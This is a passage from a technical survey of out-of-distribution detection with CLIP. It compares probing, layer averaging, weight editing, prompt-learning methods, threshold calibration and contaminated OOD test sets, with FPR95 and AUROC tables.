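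On the standard test, labelled images help classification more than detection. NegLabel, which uses a word list and no images, has an FPR95 of 25.40% with CLIP-B, about 10 points lower than the best probe on the same encoder. Both methods use the same embedding, so a user can run the probe for classification and NegLabel for detection with almost no extra computation.

### Why Mahalanobis distance does badly on CLIP

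Ming and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP-B's image features. With ImageNet-1k as the known classes, its AUROC averaged 73.14%, compared with 90.77% for MCM. When ten ImageNet classes were known and twenty similar ones were OOD, its FPR95 was 78.32%, compared with 5.00% for MCM. But it did very well on Waterbirds, so it can work with these features.

One likely cause is the length of the features. CLIP's training objective scales every embedding to length 1 before comparing it with a caption, so training doesn't control the length of the unscaled vector. Ming and colleagues used the unscaled vectors because the Mahalanobis distance assumes a Gaussian distribution, which points on a sphere cannot follow.

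*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives a reason to do the opposite. The length of a Gaussian vector varies little when it has many dimensions. With 1,024 directions of equal variance around zero, it varies by only about 2%, so the points lie close to a sphere. The lengths of real feature vectors often vary far more. In a SwinV2 model, images with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether or not they showed a known class. An OOD image with a short vector, such as a plain black picture, could therefore be mistaken for a known class.

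The remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages and the covariance. Scaling also made the spread of the individual classes more alike, which matters because the method uses one covariance matrix for all of them. For the SwinV2 model, the measured mismatch between class spreads fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Across 44 ImageNet models, scaling consistently improved detection.

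Scaling vectors to length 1 would probably help CLIP too, but the size of the gain is uncertain because those 44 models are ImageNet classifiers. Length 1 is also not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its length and find that the best power depends on the model and the dataset. They choose the power using only known-class images.

The second cause is that CLIP's embeddings contain much that is unrelated to the user's classes, such as a photo's style and setting. The evidence is that detection improves with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which cancels the directions in the embedding that carry this information. On an unmodified CLIP ViT-G, Adaloglou and colleagues found that it beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by 10.75 points of AUROC, averaged over four pairs of datasets. Janiak and colleagues also saw the largest gains from the relative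 distance on models not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The covariance is also hard to estimate from a small dataset. A 512-value embedding has a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries. ImageNet has plenty of images to estimate these, but the factory with forty defects and 16 photos of each has only 640. Subtracting the forty class averages leaves 600 independent deviations for 512 dimensions, so the estimated matrix is barely invertible and its inverse is mostly noise.

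### Training the layer on CLIP's own labels

Adaloglou and colleagues propose pseudo-label probing (PLP) for users who have many photos of the known classes but no labels for them. Using CLIP, PLP assigns each photo the class name with the highest similarity. It then trains a linear layer on those assignments and scores new images with energy or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Adaloglou and colleagues did not test PLP on Places, because many of its images show an ImageNet class. The table therefore averages FPR95 over the other three standard sets. It also includes the MCM results that Ming and colleagues published for the same sets.

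| Encoder | MCM, Ming and colleagues | MCM, Adaloglou and colleagues | PLP with energy | Probe on true labels with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 42.09% | 49.28% | 53.49% | 41.88% |
| ViT-L | 39.09% | 45.35% | 39.66% | 31.40% |
| ViT-H | not tested | 50.07% | 41.50% | 21.78% |
| ViT-G | not tested | 47.38% | 29.43% | 21.04% |

PLP works best with the largest encoder. CLIP-B gives about a third of ImageNet photos the wrong pseudo-label, and the layer learns those mistakes. PLP also lowered the average classification accuracy of the two smaller models.

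The baseline also needs care, because Adaloglou and colleagues got worse results from MCM than Ming and colleagues originally published. They attribute the gap to Ming and colleagues having used weights trained on other data. But Ming and colleagues used OpenAI's weights, downloaded from Hugging Face, and the SeTAR team's own run of MCM averaged 43.09%, close to the published 42.74%. Against the published figures, PLP is no better than MCM for ViT-L and clearly worse for ViT-B. For ViT-H and ViT-G, the table has only Adaloglou and colleagues' weaker MCM results.

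### Averaging over the encoder's layers

MCM uses only the output of a Vision Transformer's last layer. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) also use earlier layers. They pass each layer's representation of the whole image through CLIP's final projection to get one embedding per layer, compute an MCM score for each embedding, and average the scores of a few layers, always including the last.

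To choose the layers, the method computes each candidate combination's averaged score on unlabelled images of the known classes. It sorts the scores into a histogram with bin shares p_b and keeps the combination with the lowest entropy, −Σ p_b log p_b. Low entropy means that known images get similar scores. With twelve layers, there are 561 combinations of two to five layers that include the last, and choosing among them takes about 50 seconds.

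With ViT-B/16, the average FPR95 fell from 42.27% to 30.70%. In the published results for the individual sets, SUN gets worse and Textures improves most. This contradicts the paper's description and may mean that two columns are swapped, which would not change the average. Combining the method with negative labels gave smaller gains, from 25.40% to 23.79% for NegLabel and from 17.51% to 15.52% for CSP.

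The method's benefit depends heavily on the model. It made almost no difference on ViT-L/14 (37.16% against 37.09%), and newer models of the same general type, such as SigLIP 2, improved less reliably than CLIP. The averaging also contributes more than the entropy rule, since randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, though results varied much more between choices. The entropy rule uses only known images, so it can't measure whether OOD images get different scores.

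The user needs access to the encoder's inner layers, which an embedding service doesn't provide. Running time rose by about 3% for ViT-B/16, less than the variation between measurements.

### Editing the weights without gradients

SeTAR stretches the idea of a frozen encoder. It changes CLIP's weights, but by a search instead of gradient training. Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple matrices σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, ordered by their size σ_i, and SeTAR drops the smallest ones:

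$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \widehat{W}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad r<n$$

The method edits one matrix per layer, working from the top of the image encoder down, then from the top of the text encoder down. For each matrix, it tries removing 5% to 40% of the terms in steps of 5%. It keeps the option with the lowest loss on known-class images, or leaves the matrix unchanged if no option lowers the loss. The loss rewards correct classification and penalises background patches that resemble a class name. CLIP-B required 192 trials, which took about 20 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

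| Score, CLIP-B | FPR95 before | FPR95 after SeTAR |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.09% | 40.24% |
| GL-MCM | 35.29% | 33.12% |
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 23.09% |

The gains are 2 to 3 points, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changes (64.07% before, 63.97% after). Editing only the image encoder gives nearly the same results (40.27% with MCM and 32.97% with GL-MCM), so a user can skip the text encoder and halve the search.

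Because the weights change, the owner of an image archive has to embed it again, as with a newly trained model.

### Combining three classifiers

COOkeD averages the probabilities of an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes, zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe. Its score is the negative entropy of the average:

$$\bar p_k=\tfrac13\left(p_k^{\text{classifier}}+p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}+p_k^{\text{probe}}\right),\qquad S(x)=\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

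Suppose the ordinary classifier gives a photo of a bat 90% for owl, zero-shot CLIP gives it 90% for heron, and the probe gives it 90% for sparrow, with 5% for each of the other two classes. Averaging the three predictions gives 33% for every class, the most uncertain result possible. Averaging only the highest probability from each would give 90% and hide the disagreement. COOkeD also tested this second method, which consistently performed worst.

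The ImageNet experiments used a downloaded, already trained ResNet-50, so only the probe needed training. With CLIP-B, the full ensemble classified 79.76% of images correctly, against 76.18% for the ResNet-50 alone. Its AUROC on far-OOD images was 93.48%, above MCM's 91.33% but below NegLabel's 94.65%. That far-OOD test replaces SUN and Places with another photo collection. SCALE, applied to the ResNet-50 without CLIP, reached 96.53%.

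COOkeD is therefore not the best detector for ImageNet. Its developers value it for doing consistently well across different kinds of data, including images that CLIP handles poorly. Users whose classes differ from ImageNet's would have to train the ordinary classifier themselves. A ResNet-50 adds about 0.4 milliseconds per image to the 0.7 that a ViT-B/16 takes, according to Adaloglou and colleagues' speed measurements.

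| Method | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up for ImageNet | Added cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with MSP or energy | Labelled images | Embeddings | 15 minutes to 5 hours, mostly encoding | Almost none |
| Probe with ViM | Labelled images | Embeddings | Same as a probe | Almost none |
| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | A classifier trained on the known classes; for ReAct, also known images | Features and weights of the last layer | Minutes, once the classifier exists | Almost none |
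| Mahalanobis, ordinary or relative | Labelled images | Embeddings | Same as a probe, without the training | Almost none |
| Nearest neighbours | Unlabelled known images | Embeddings | Same as a probe, without the training | About 4% more computation with all of ImageNet stored |
| PLP | Class names, unlabelled known images | Embeddings | Same as a probe | Almost none |
| Intermediate layers | Class names, unlabelled known images | Features of the inner layers | About a minute | About 3% |
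| SeTAR | Class names, labelled images | Weights | 20 minutes | None |
| COOkeD | Class names, labelled images | Embeddings, plus a separate classifier | A probe, plus training the classifier if none exists | About 0.4 milliseconds |

### Images altered to pass as known

Most of these scores are computed from CLIP's image embedding, so anyone who can control the embedding can control the score. Adaloglou and colleagues altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos so that their embeddings matched those of randomly chosen known images from CIFAR-100. They used 250 small gradient steps per photo, and the changes were invisible to people. On CLIP ViT-G, AUROC fell from 87.6% to 50.3% for the nearest-neighbour score and from 94.2% to 49.5% for the class-name score, leaving both near chance.

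The attack requires the encoder's weights, which are public for most CLIP models. A separate classifier like the one in COOkeD might catch some altered images, since an image made to fool CLIP may not fool a ResNet. But an attacker who knew about the second network could make images that fool both.

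## Training a few prompt vectors

A linear probe ignores CLIP's text encoder, while prompt learning keeps it and trains the words around the class names. NegLabel's results varied with the template, and Jiang and colleagues found that words such as "blurry" or "dark" made detection worse. Instead of testing templates by trial and error, prompt learning uses gradient descent on labelled images.

### What CoOp trains

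The basic method is CoOp (Context Optimization), which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. CLIP's text encoder first turns every token (a word or part of one) into 512 numbers. CoOp replaces "a photo of a" with M trainable vectors of that size, which need not correspond to any real word, and puts the class name after them:

$$\text{prompt}_k=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\text{name of class }k]$$

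All classes share the same vectors, so with M = 16 there are only 8,192 numbers to train. Both encoders stay frozen. The loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), with the prompts' text embeddings as the classifier. With 16 images per ImageNet class, training makes 50 passes over the data in batches of 32, or 25,000 steps.

Training so few numbers still takes hours because the vectors are inputs to the text encoder, so the gradient has to pass back through all of its layers to reach them. The softmax also compares each image with every class, so each step has to encode all 1,000 prompts, even for a batch of 32 images. The operation counts in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) work out to about 5.9 billion operations per prompt. Each step therefore takes about 5.9 trillion operations for the prompts and about 1.1 trillion for 32 images in a ViT-B/16, not counting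 the backward pass, which only the text encoder needs.

The backward pass also determines how much memory training needs, because the processor must keep the intermediate values of every prompt. By a rough count, these values take about 15 GB for 1,000 classes in 16-bit numbers and 0.6 GB for the factory with forty defects.

*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports training times for three prompt-learning methods on ImageNet, using a V100. CoOp took 341 minutes and the slowest method took 475. Even at the A100 price of $1.38 an hour, that run would cost about $11. A linear probe is cheaper still, even on the whole ImageNet training set.

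Prompts have an advantage when there are few training images. Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on 16 images per class and raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 66.73% to 71.92%, while a linear probe on the same images reached 65.85%. Fine-tuning the image encoder of a ResNet-50 on so few images lowered its accuracy from 58.18% to 18.28%.

### LoCoOp: the background as the outlier

CoOp trains its prompt only to name the right class. If most of the training owls sit in trees, the trained prompt may move the "owl" embedding towards branches and leaves, and a photo of an oak then matches "owl" more closely. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed *LoCoOp* to prevent this by using the backgrounds of the training photos as examples of unfamiliar things.

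LoCoOp compares each of a photo's 196 patches with all the class names and treats a patch as background if the photo's true class is not among its 200 best matches. It then trains the prompt to be as uncertain as possible about those patches:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}-\lambda\,H(p_j),\qquad H(p_j)=-\sum_k p_{j,k}\log p_{j,k}$$

p_j is the class distribution for a background patch j, and λ is 0.25. The extra term makes training about 1.4 times as long as CoOp's and uses 1.1 times the memory. These are the average FPR95 values over the four standard sets:

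| Labelled images per class | CoOp, MCM | CoOp, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written prompt) | 42.82% | 35.47% | 42.82% | 35.47% |
| 1 | 44.81% | 36.58% | 40.17% | 33.52% |
| 4 | 40.39% | 33.82% | 36.95% | 29.61% |
| 16 | 36.83% | 30.67% | 33.98% | 28.66% |

With one image per class, CoOp detects out-of-distribution images less well than CLIP with no training. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's background term improves detection by 2 to 3 points, while switching to GL-MCM, a score that also uses image patches and needs no training, improves it by 5 to 6. LoCoOp classifies slightly less accurately than CoOp (71.7% against 72.1%). Miyai and colleagues suggest that this is because the background can help identify an object, as grass does for dogs.

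The rule for finding background patches is also sometimes wrong, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an inaccurate split between object and background produces spurious outliers. Their method, SCT, reaches 26.47%. More recent work changes which prompts are trained. *Local-Prompt* freezes the prompts for the whole image and trains separate ones for its regions. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) also trains prompts for outside classes, some with fixed labels and some with trainable ones.

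### Prompts that mean "not this class"

CLIP is bad at judging whether a negated prompt, such as "not a photo of an owl", fits an image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave it a picture of an elephant, and it matched the picture more closely with "not a photo of an elephant" than with "not a photo of a dog". They therefore train the negation, in a method called LSN (Learn to Say No).

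LSN gives every class its own set of negative prompts. An image of class y should match the negative prompt of y worse than those of the other classes, so the loss is −log of

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-v\cdot\bar t_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-v\cdot\bar t_k/\tau}}$$

where t̄ is the embedding of a negative prompt. A second term penalises similarity between the negative prompts of one class, so that they pick up different missing features. The OOD score is the MCM score minus the smallest softmax share among the negative prompts.

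This can separate the bat from the owl, which both had an MCM score of 0.352. Suppose "not owl" has a similarity of 0.10 with the owl photo and 0.19 with the bat photo, and the other two negative prompts have a similarity of 0.20 with both. The smallest share is then 0.311 for the owl and 0.331 for the bat. Subtracting these from 0.352 gives the owl a score of 0.041 and the bat 0.021. On 100 ImageNet classes, adding LSN to CoOp lowered FPR95 from 13.58% to 10.49%. On all 1,000 classes, LSN's FPR95 averages 30.22%.

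NegPrompt, the method of Li, Pang and colleagues, uses two negative prompts that all classes share. It first trains CoOp's ordinary prompt, freezes it, and then trains the negative ones from 16 images per class with

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NIS}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPD}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NND}}$$

- NIS takes a softmax over the negative prompts only and pushes it towards equal shares for every known image.
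- NPD keeps each class's negative prompts close to its ordinary prompt.
- NND pushes the negative prompts of a class apart.

According to the paper, NIS moves the negative prompts away from known images. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a softmax ignores the overall level of similarity. The term is equally small whether all negative prompts match an owl photo at 0.10 or at 0.30. The training still worked in practice, and OOD images matched the negative prompts best. The two kinds of prompt need to be trained one after the other, since training them together gave an FPR95 of 90.07%.

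NegPrompt has the best average of the prompt methods here, 23.01%, but the comparison is not quite fair because NegPrompt starts from OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION data, while LoCoOp starts from OpenAI's weights. The published gain of about 28 points over CoOp is also wrong. CoOp's four results average 38.94%, not the printed 51.68%, so the gain is about 16 points.

### Outliers cut from known images

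*ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) creates outliers by cropping the training photos. The method cuts 256 random pieces from each photo, then keeps the 32 that best match the class name as known examples and the 32 that match it worst as outliers. Because the outliers come from the same photos, they resemble the known classes more than random images would.

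The method trains one prompt per class and 100 extra prompts with no class name. S(x) is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes, as in NegLabel. With x′ for an outlier crop and h for the embeddings of the extra prompts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x)+0.3\,\log S(x')+0.2\,\operatorname{mean}_{c<j}(h_c\cdot h_j)$$

The last term keeps the extra prompts from becoming copies of one another. Three passes over four images per class take 12,000 steps, about half as many as CoOp uses on ImageNet.

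Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08% with four training images per class, but that average excludes SUN. Including SUN's 42.03% raises it to 30.07%. They left SUN out because they judged that 145 of 400 randomly sampled SUN photos show an ImageNet class. On the three sets they kept, NegLabel, which uses no training images, averages 27.02%, about one percentage point worse than the trained prompts.

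### LAPT: training images without a photographer

*LAPT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) requires only class names from the user. It mines negative labels as NegLabel does and collects training images for all the labels by retrieving them from a web-scale collection or generating them from text. It trains one set of prompt vectors for the known classes and another for the negative labels.

LAPT trains with ordinary cross-entropy loss and uses two kinds of mixing to make up for the poor quality of automatically obtained images. It blends image embeddings with text embeddings of the same class to reduce noise, and it blends known examples and their labels with negative ones to create intermediate training examples.

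Retrieving pictures takes less compute than generating them. At the 4.7 seconds per picture mentioned earlier, generating 16 pictures for each of 1,000 classes would take 21 GPU-hours, and generating 16 for each of 10,000 negative labels would take another 209. Encoding all 11,000 labels at every step would also take eleven times CoOp's memory, so a user with one ordinary GPU would have to encode only a sample of them at each step.

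LAPT's result on the standard test was 23.40%, 2 points better than NegLabel's. The gain was larger on near-OOD images, where LAPT beat the best hand-written template by 10.76 points. The best wording was "The nice {label}." for far-OOD images and "a photo of a {label}" for near-OOD images.

### CLIPN: a second text encoder

CLIPN belongs apart from the others because it trains an encoder, along with 16 vectors that stand for "no". Wang and colleagues copy CLIP's text encoder and train the copy on CC-3M, a public set of about three million captioned images, while the two original encoders stay frozen. For image i and caption j, let q_ij be the probability that the "no" version of the caption fits better than the caption itself. The loss is

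$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1N\sum_i\log(1-q_{ii})-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log q_{ij}+\frac1N\sum_i\big(2-\lVert t_i-\bar t_i\rVert\big)$$

The first term teaches the model that the "no" version of an image's own caption is wrong, and the second that the "no" version of any other caption is right. The third pushes each caption and its negation in opposite directions. At detection time, the score is Σ p_k(1 − q_k), where p_k is the probability of class k and q_k is the "no" encoder's probability that the image is not in that class. If CLIP is almost certain that the bat is an owl but q for "owl" is 0.73, the score is about 0.27.

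CLIPN's training run made ten passes over CC-3M, or about 30 million images, on four RTX 3090s. Wang and colleagues report 0.49 seconds per step of 64 images for ViT-L/14. At that speed, the run would take 64 hours, or about 255 GPU-hours. A ViT-B/16 should need well under half of that. CLIPN's FPR95 is 31.10% with LAION-trained weights, and Wang and colleagues are unsure how well it works on medical or satellite images.

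### Cost and results side by side

| Method | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up for ImageNet-1k | Added cost per image | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp with MCM | 16 labelled images per class | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | 5.7 hours on a V100 | Almost none | 36.83% |
| CLIPN | Class names; captioned images, once | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | Up to about 255 GPU-hours once, then seconds | Almost none | 31.10% |
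| LSN | Labelled images | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | A CoOp run plus negative prompts for each class | Almost none | 30.22% |
| ID-like | 4 labelled images per class | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | 12,000 steps | Almost none | 30.07% |
| LoCoOp | 16 labelled images per class | Patch features, text-encoder weights | 7.9 hours on a V100 | About 3 milliseconds | 28.66% |
| LAPT | Class names, a word list, an image source | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | Collecting images, then a training run | Same as NegLabel | 23.40% |
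| NegPrompt | 16 labelled images per class | Embeddings, text-encoder weights | 7.4 hours on a V100 | Almost none | 23.01% |

Methods that do no gradient training on labels now outperform all of these. CSP, which needs class names and a word list, has an FPR95 of 17.51%, and TANL, which also learns from live images, has 9.81%. Even NegLabel, at 25.40%, beats every method in the table except the last two. Someone who wants only a detector has little reason to train prompts for everyday classes.

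### When the class list changes

If all classes share the same prompt vectors, the user can in principle add a class without training by putting its name after those vectors. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's vectors work poorly for new classes, even ones from the same dataset. It proposed CoCoOp, which adds a vector computed from each image. The text encoder then has to run for every image, and Miyai and colleagues measured 149 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp, against 2.59 for LoCoOp with MCM.

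Li, Pang and colleagues tested transfer directly. They trained on images of the first 100 ImageNet classes, all of them animals, and then ran the detectors with all 1,000 as known classes:

| Method | Trained on all classes | Trained on 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94% | 45.28% |
| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% |
| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% |

After the transfer, CoOp does worse than untrained MCM (42.74% FPR95) and LoCoOp does worse than untrained GL-MCM (35.25%), while NegPrompt keeps most of its advantage. NegPrompt loses more on a finer task, where half of ImageNet's hunting dogs are the known classes and other four-legged animals are OOD. Training on only a tenth of the classes in that task raised its FPR95 from 7.60% to 19.89%.

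When the factory adds its forty-first defect, an owner who uses shared negative prompts can first try just adding the new name, which takes a few seconds and requires a new threshold. Class-specific prompts, such as LSN's, need photos of the new defect and another training run. With 41 classes the run should take minutes, and finding 16 good photos of a rare defect will probably take longer. In both cases the image encoder stays the same, so stored embeddings remain valid.

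### Where trained prompts still help

Trained prompts improve classification most on specialised subjects. With 16 images per class, Zhou and colleagues gained more than 45 points of accuracy on satellite images, more than 20 on textures, and more than 10 on flowers, car models and aircraft. A linear probe, which needs no access to the text encoder, did about as well as CoOp on several of these, including the satellite images. Unlike the probe, a trained prompt still produces text embeddings, which a user can combine with negative labels.

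The evidence that prompt training improves detection among closely related classes is weaker than the comparison with MCM suggests. On the hunting dogs, NegPrompt's 7.60% is far below MCM's 56.40%, but taking the highest raw output gives 8.69% with no prompt training. The gain was clearer on a mixture of common classes, where NegPrompt had 22.89% and the highest raw output had 34.34%.

Trained prompts can also improve a detector that needs no training of its own. When Hu and colleagues initialized their online prototypes from LAPT's prompts instead of hand-written ones, FPR95 fell from 12.79% to 10.16%. The prompts need training once for each class list, and the prototypes still adapt during use.

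## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Every detector outputs a score, whether it uses trained prompts, a word list or only class names, and someone has to decide which scores are too low. Research papers mostly skip this step by taking the threshold from the known-class images in the test set. A user deploying a detector has no such test set and has to get the threshold some other way.

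### A threshold from the user's own images

The procedure is simple:

1. Collect images of the known classes from the deployment itself, with the same cameras, lighting and image processing.
2. Check that each one shows a known class. Which class it is doesn't matter.
3. Score them with exactly the encoder and prompts that will be in use.
4. Sort the scores and take the 5th percentile as the threshold. With 1,000 images, that is the 50th lowest score.

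Photos from ImageNet or the web are a poor substitute for a fixed camera's own images when setting the threshold. They are often sharper and better framed, so known objects in them probably score higher. A threshold based on them would then flag more than 5% of the camera's images of known objects.

The threshold also depends on which images happen to be in the sample. With n images, the share of future known-class images that it flags varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about

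$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{n}}$$

The table gives the range that covers 95% of samples.

| Images used to set the threshold | Known images flagged in use | False alarms per 10,000 known images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 160 to 990 |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 370 to 640 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 460 to 540 |

With 100 images, the estimate of the false-alarm rate is close to a guess, while 1,000 images are enough for most purposes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 1,000 images for the threshold and uses another 1,000 to fit its detector. As after fine-tuning, the threshold needs images that the detector has not been fitted to. The factory's 640 photos are enough to bring the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate down to 0.9 points, but the factory can't use them for the threshold if it has already trained prompts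 on them.

These figures assume independent images. A thousand frames from one video of one heron are worth little more than a single photo.

### With no known-class images

A "zero-shot" detector needs only class names to compute its score, but the user can't tell from the names which scores real photos will get. This problem is worst for MCM, whose scores are just above 1/K and shift with the length of the list of names. NegLabel's score has a natural midpoint of 0.5, where the known classes and the negative labels get equal shares of the softmax. Hu and colleagues set cut-offs on this score for their updates without using any known-class images. A user could likewise start with 0.5, but wouldn't know whether it accepts 99% of the known images or 80%.

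A better way is to set the threshold using the incoming images, which don't need labels. If the user sets it at the 5th percentile of the first 10,000 images' scores, it flags 500 of them. If 200 of the 10,000 are OOD, then between 300 and 500 of the flagged images are known ones, depending on how many OOD images the detector catches. That is 3.1% to 5.1% of the 9,800 known images, so the threshold is close to the intended one. This method fails when OOD images are common. If they make up 20% of the stream, the 500 flagged images may all be OOD, and at least 1,500 other OOD images go undetected.

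Looking at the images is better still. Someone who spends five seconds on each can sort 1,000 of them into "on the list" and "not on the list" in under an hour and a half. So unless known objects are rare, known-class images should be available from the first day of use.

### One day of traffic

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, of which 200 (2%) are OOD and 9,800 are known. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known images flags the other 490. The number of OOD images it catches depends on FPR95. The table compares a perfect detector with the online-prototype detector of Hu and colleagues, whose FPR95 is 12.79% on the standard test and 52.86% on OOD images that resemble the known classes.

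| | FPR95 of 12.79% | FPR95 of 52.86% | FPR95 of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images caught | 174 | 94 | 200 |
| Known images flagged | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 26% | 16% | 29% |
| OOD share of accepted images | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0% |

Even the perfect detector is wrong about most of the images it flags, because known images are so much more common. If π is the OOD share of the traffic, the share of correct flags is

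$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95})+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

With ten OOD images a day instead of 200, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct at an FPR95 of 12.79%. People tend to stop checking flags carefully when nearly all of them are wrong.

The user can accept 99% of known images instead, which cuts the false alarms from 490 to 98. The detector then also misses more OOD images, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many because it covers only the 95% threshold. The choice depends on how harmful a missed image is compared with an unnecessary check. A wrong bird name in a hobbyist's album does almost no harm, but a missed defect may be serious.

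### OOD images that resemble the known classes

The OpenOOD benchmark has two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from other ImageNet categories that lie close to the thousand in WordNet's hierarchy, and NINCO is a smaller, hand-checked set. Hu and colleagues list these results for CLIP-B/16:

| Method | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
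| MCM | 79.02% | 68.54% | 60.11% |
| NegLabel | 69.45% | 23.73% | 75.18% |
| AdaNeg | 67.51% | 17.31% | 76.70% |
| LAPT | 58.94% | 24.86% | 82.63% |
| Hu and colleagues | 52.86% | 13.22% | 85.80% |

NegLabel cuts MCM's far-OOD errors by almost two-thirds and its near-OOD errors by about an eighth. LAPT, which trains prompts, is slightly worse than NegLabel on far-OOD images but more than 10 points better on near-OOD ones. Even the best method here accepts more than half of the near-OOD images.

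How far MCM trails NegLabel is uncertain. With the same encoder and the same two sets, *COOkeD* lists a near-OOD AUROC of 68.90% for MCM, almost 9 points above the earlier figure, and 73.15% for NegLabel. By these figures, NegLabel leads by about 4 points instead of 15. The two teams used different prompt templates, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers do well on this test. SCALE on a ResNet-50 has a near-OOD AUROC of 81.36%, better than every CLIP method in the table that neither trains prompts nor adjusts prototypes by gradient descent. The highest near-OOD leaderboard figure that *COOkeD* lists is 95.22%, for CombOOD. That figure is somewhat suspect because CombOOD does worse on far-OOD images (90.24%), while every other method in the ImageNet-1k list does better on them. *COOkeD* also reports that problems with CombOOD's implementation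 prevented tests on other datasets.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test. It starts from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators judged each image with the help of a language model's description and reverse image search, and a third joined them for disputed cases. They agreed that 655 images show something identifiable outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images got into ImageNet because people mistook them for a known class, so they are a worst case, and few real streams would contain many like them.

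The table gives the FPR95 on these 655 images for CLIP-B/16 and for SigLIP2-g, a newer and much larger model. Every row except the first uses the NegLabel score.

| Negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (the best of seven scores) | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Written by a language model | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| True names of the OOD objects | 33.6% | 6.0% |

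For the third row, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a GPT model for 20 close relatives of every known class and removed any that were class names, which left about 19,600 labels. The method requires class names, a language model and access to embeddings. Set-up takes 1,000 queries, and each image needs about twice as much extra computation as with NegLabel's usual 10,000 words, which is still very little.

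They conclude that the images are recognisable and that the main problem is the missing words. This is convincing for the large model. But CLIP-B/16 still accepts a third of the images when it has the right names, so missing words are only part of the problem for the encoder used in most published comparisons. The results in the first two rows are also slightly optimistic, because the team chose the best score and the length of the WordNet list using the same 655 images.

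### Known objects in the OOD test sets

Some of the errors reported for detectors are correct decisions, because some test images labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) show ImageNet classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random images from each popular OOD set for ImageNet and counted those that show an object from one of the thousand classes, even in the background.

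| OOD set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, an OOD image happens to include a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. De la Jara and colleagues also found one photograph in both Places, under "igloo," and ImageNet's validation set. A detector gives it the same score both times, but the test counts it once as known and once as OOD.

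Contamination penalises good detectors most. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a Vision Transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and was marked wrong for accepting the photo, while a weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and was marked right for rejecting it. When they removed contaminated images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a Vision Transformer fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 with the Mahalanobis distance.

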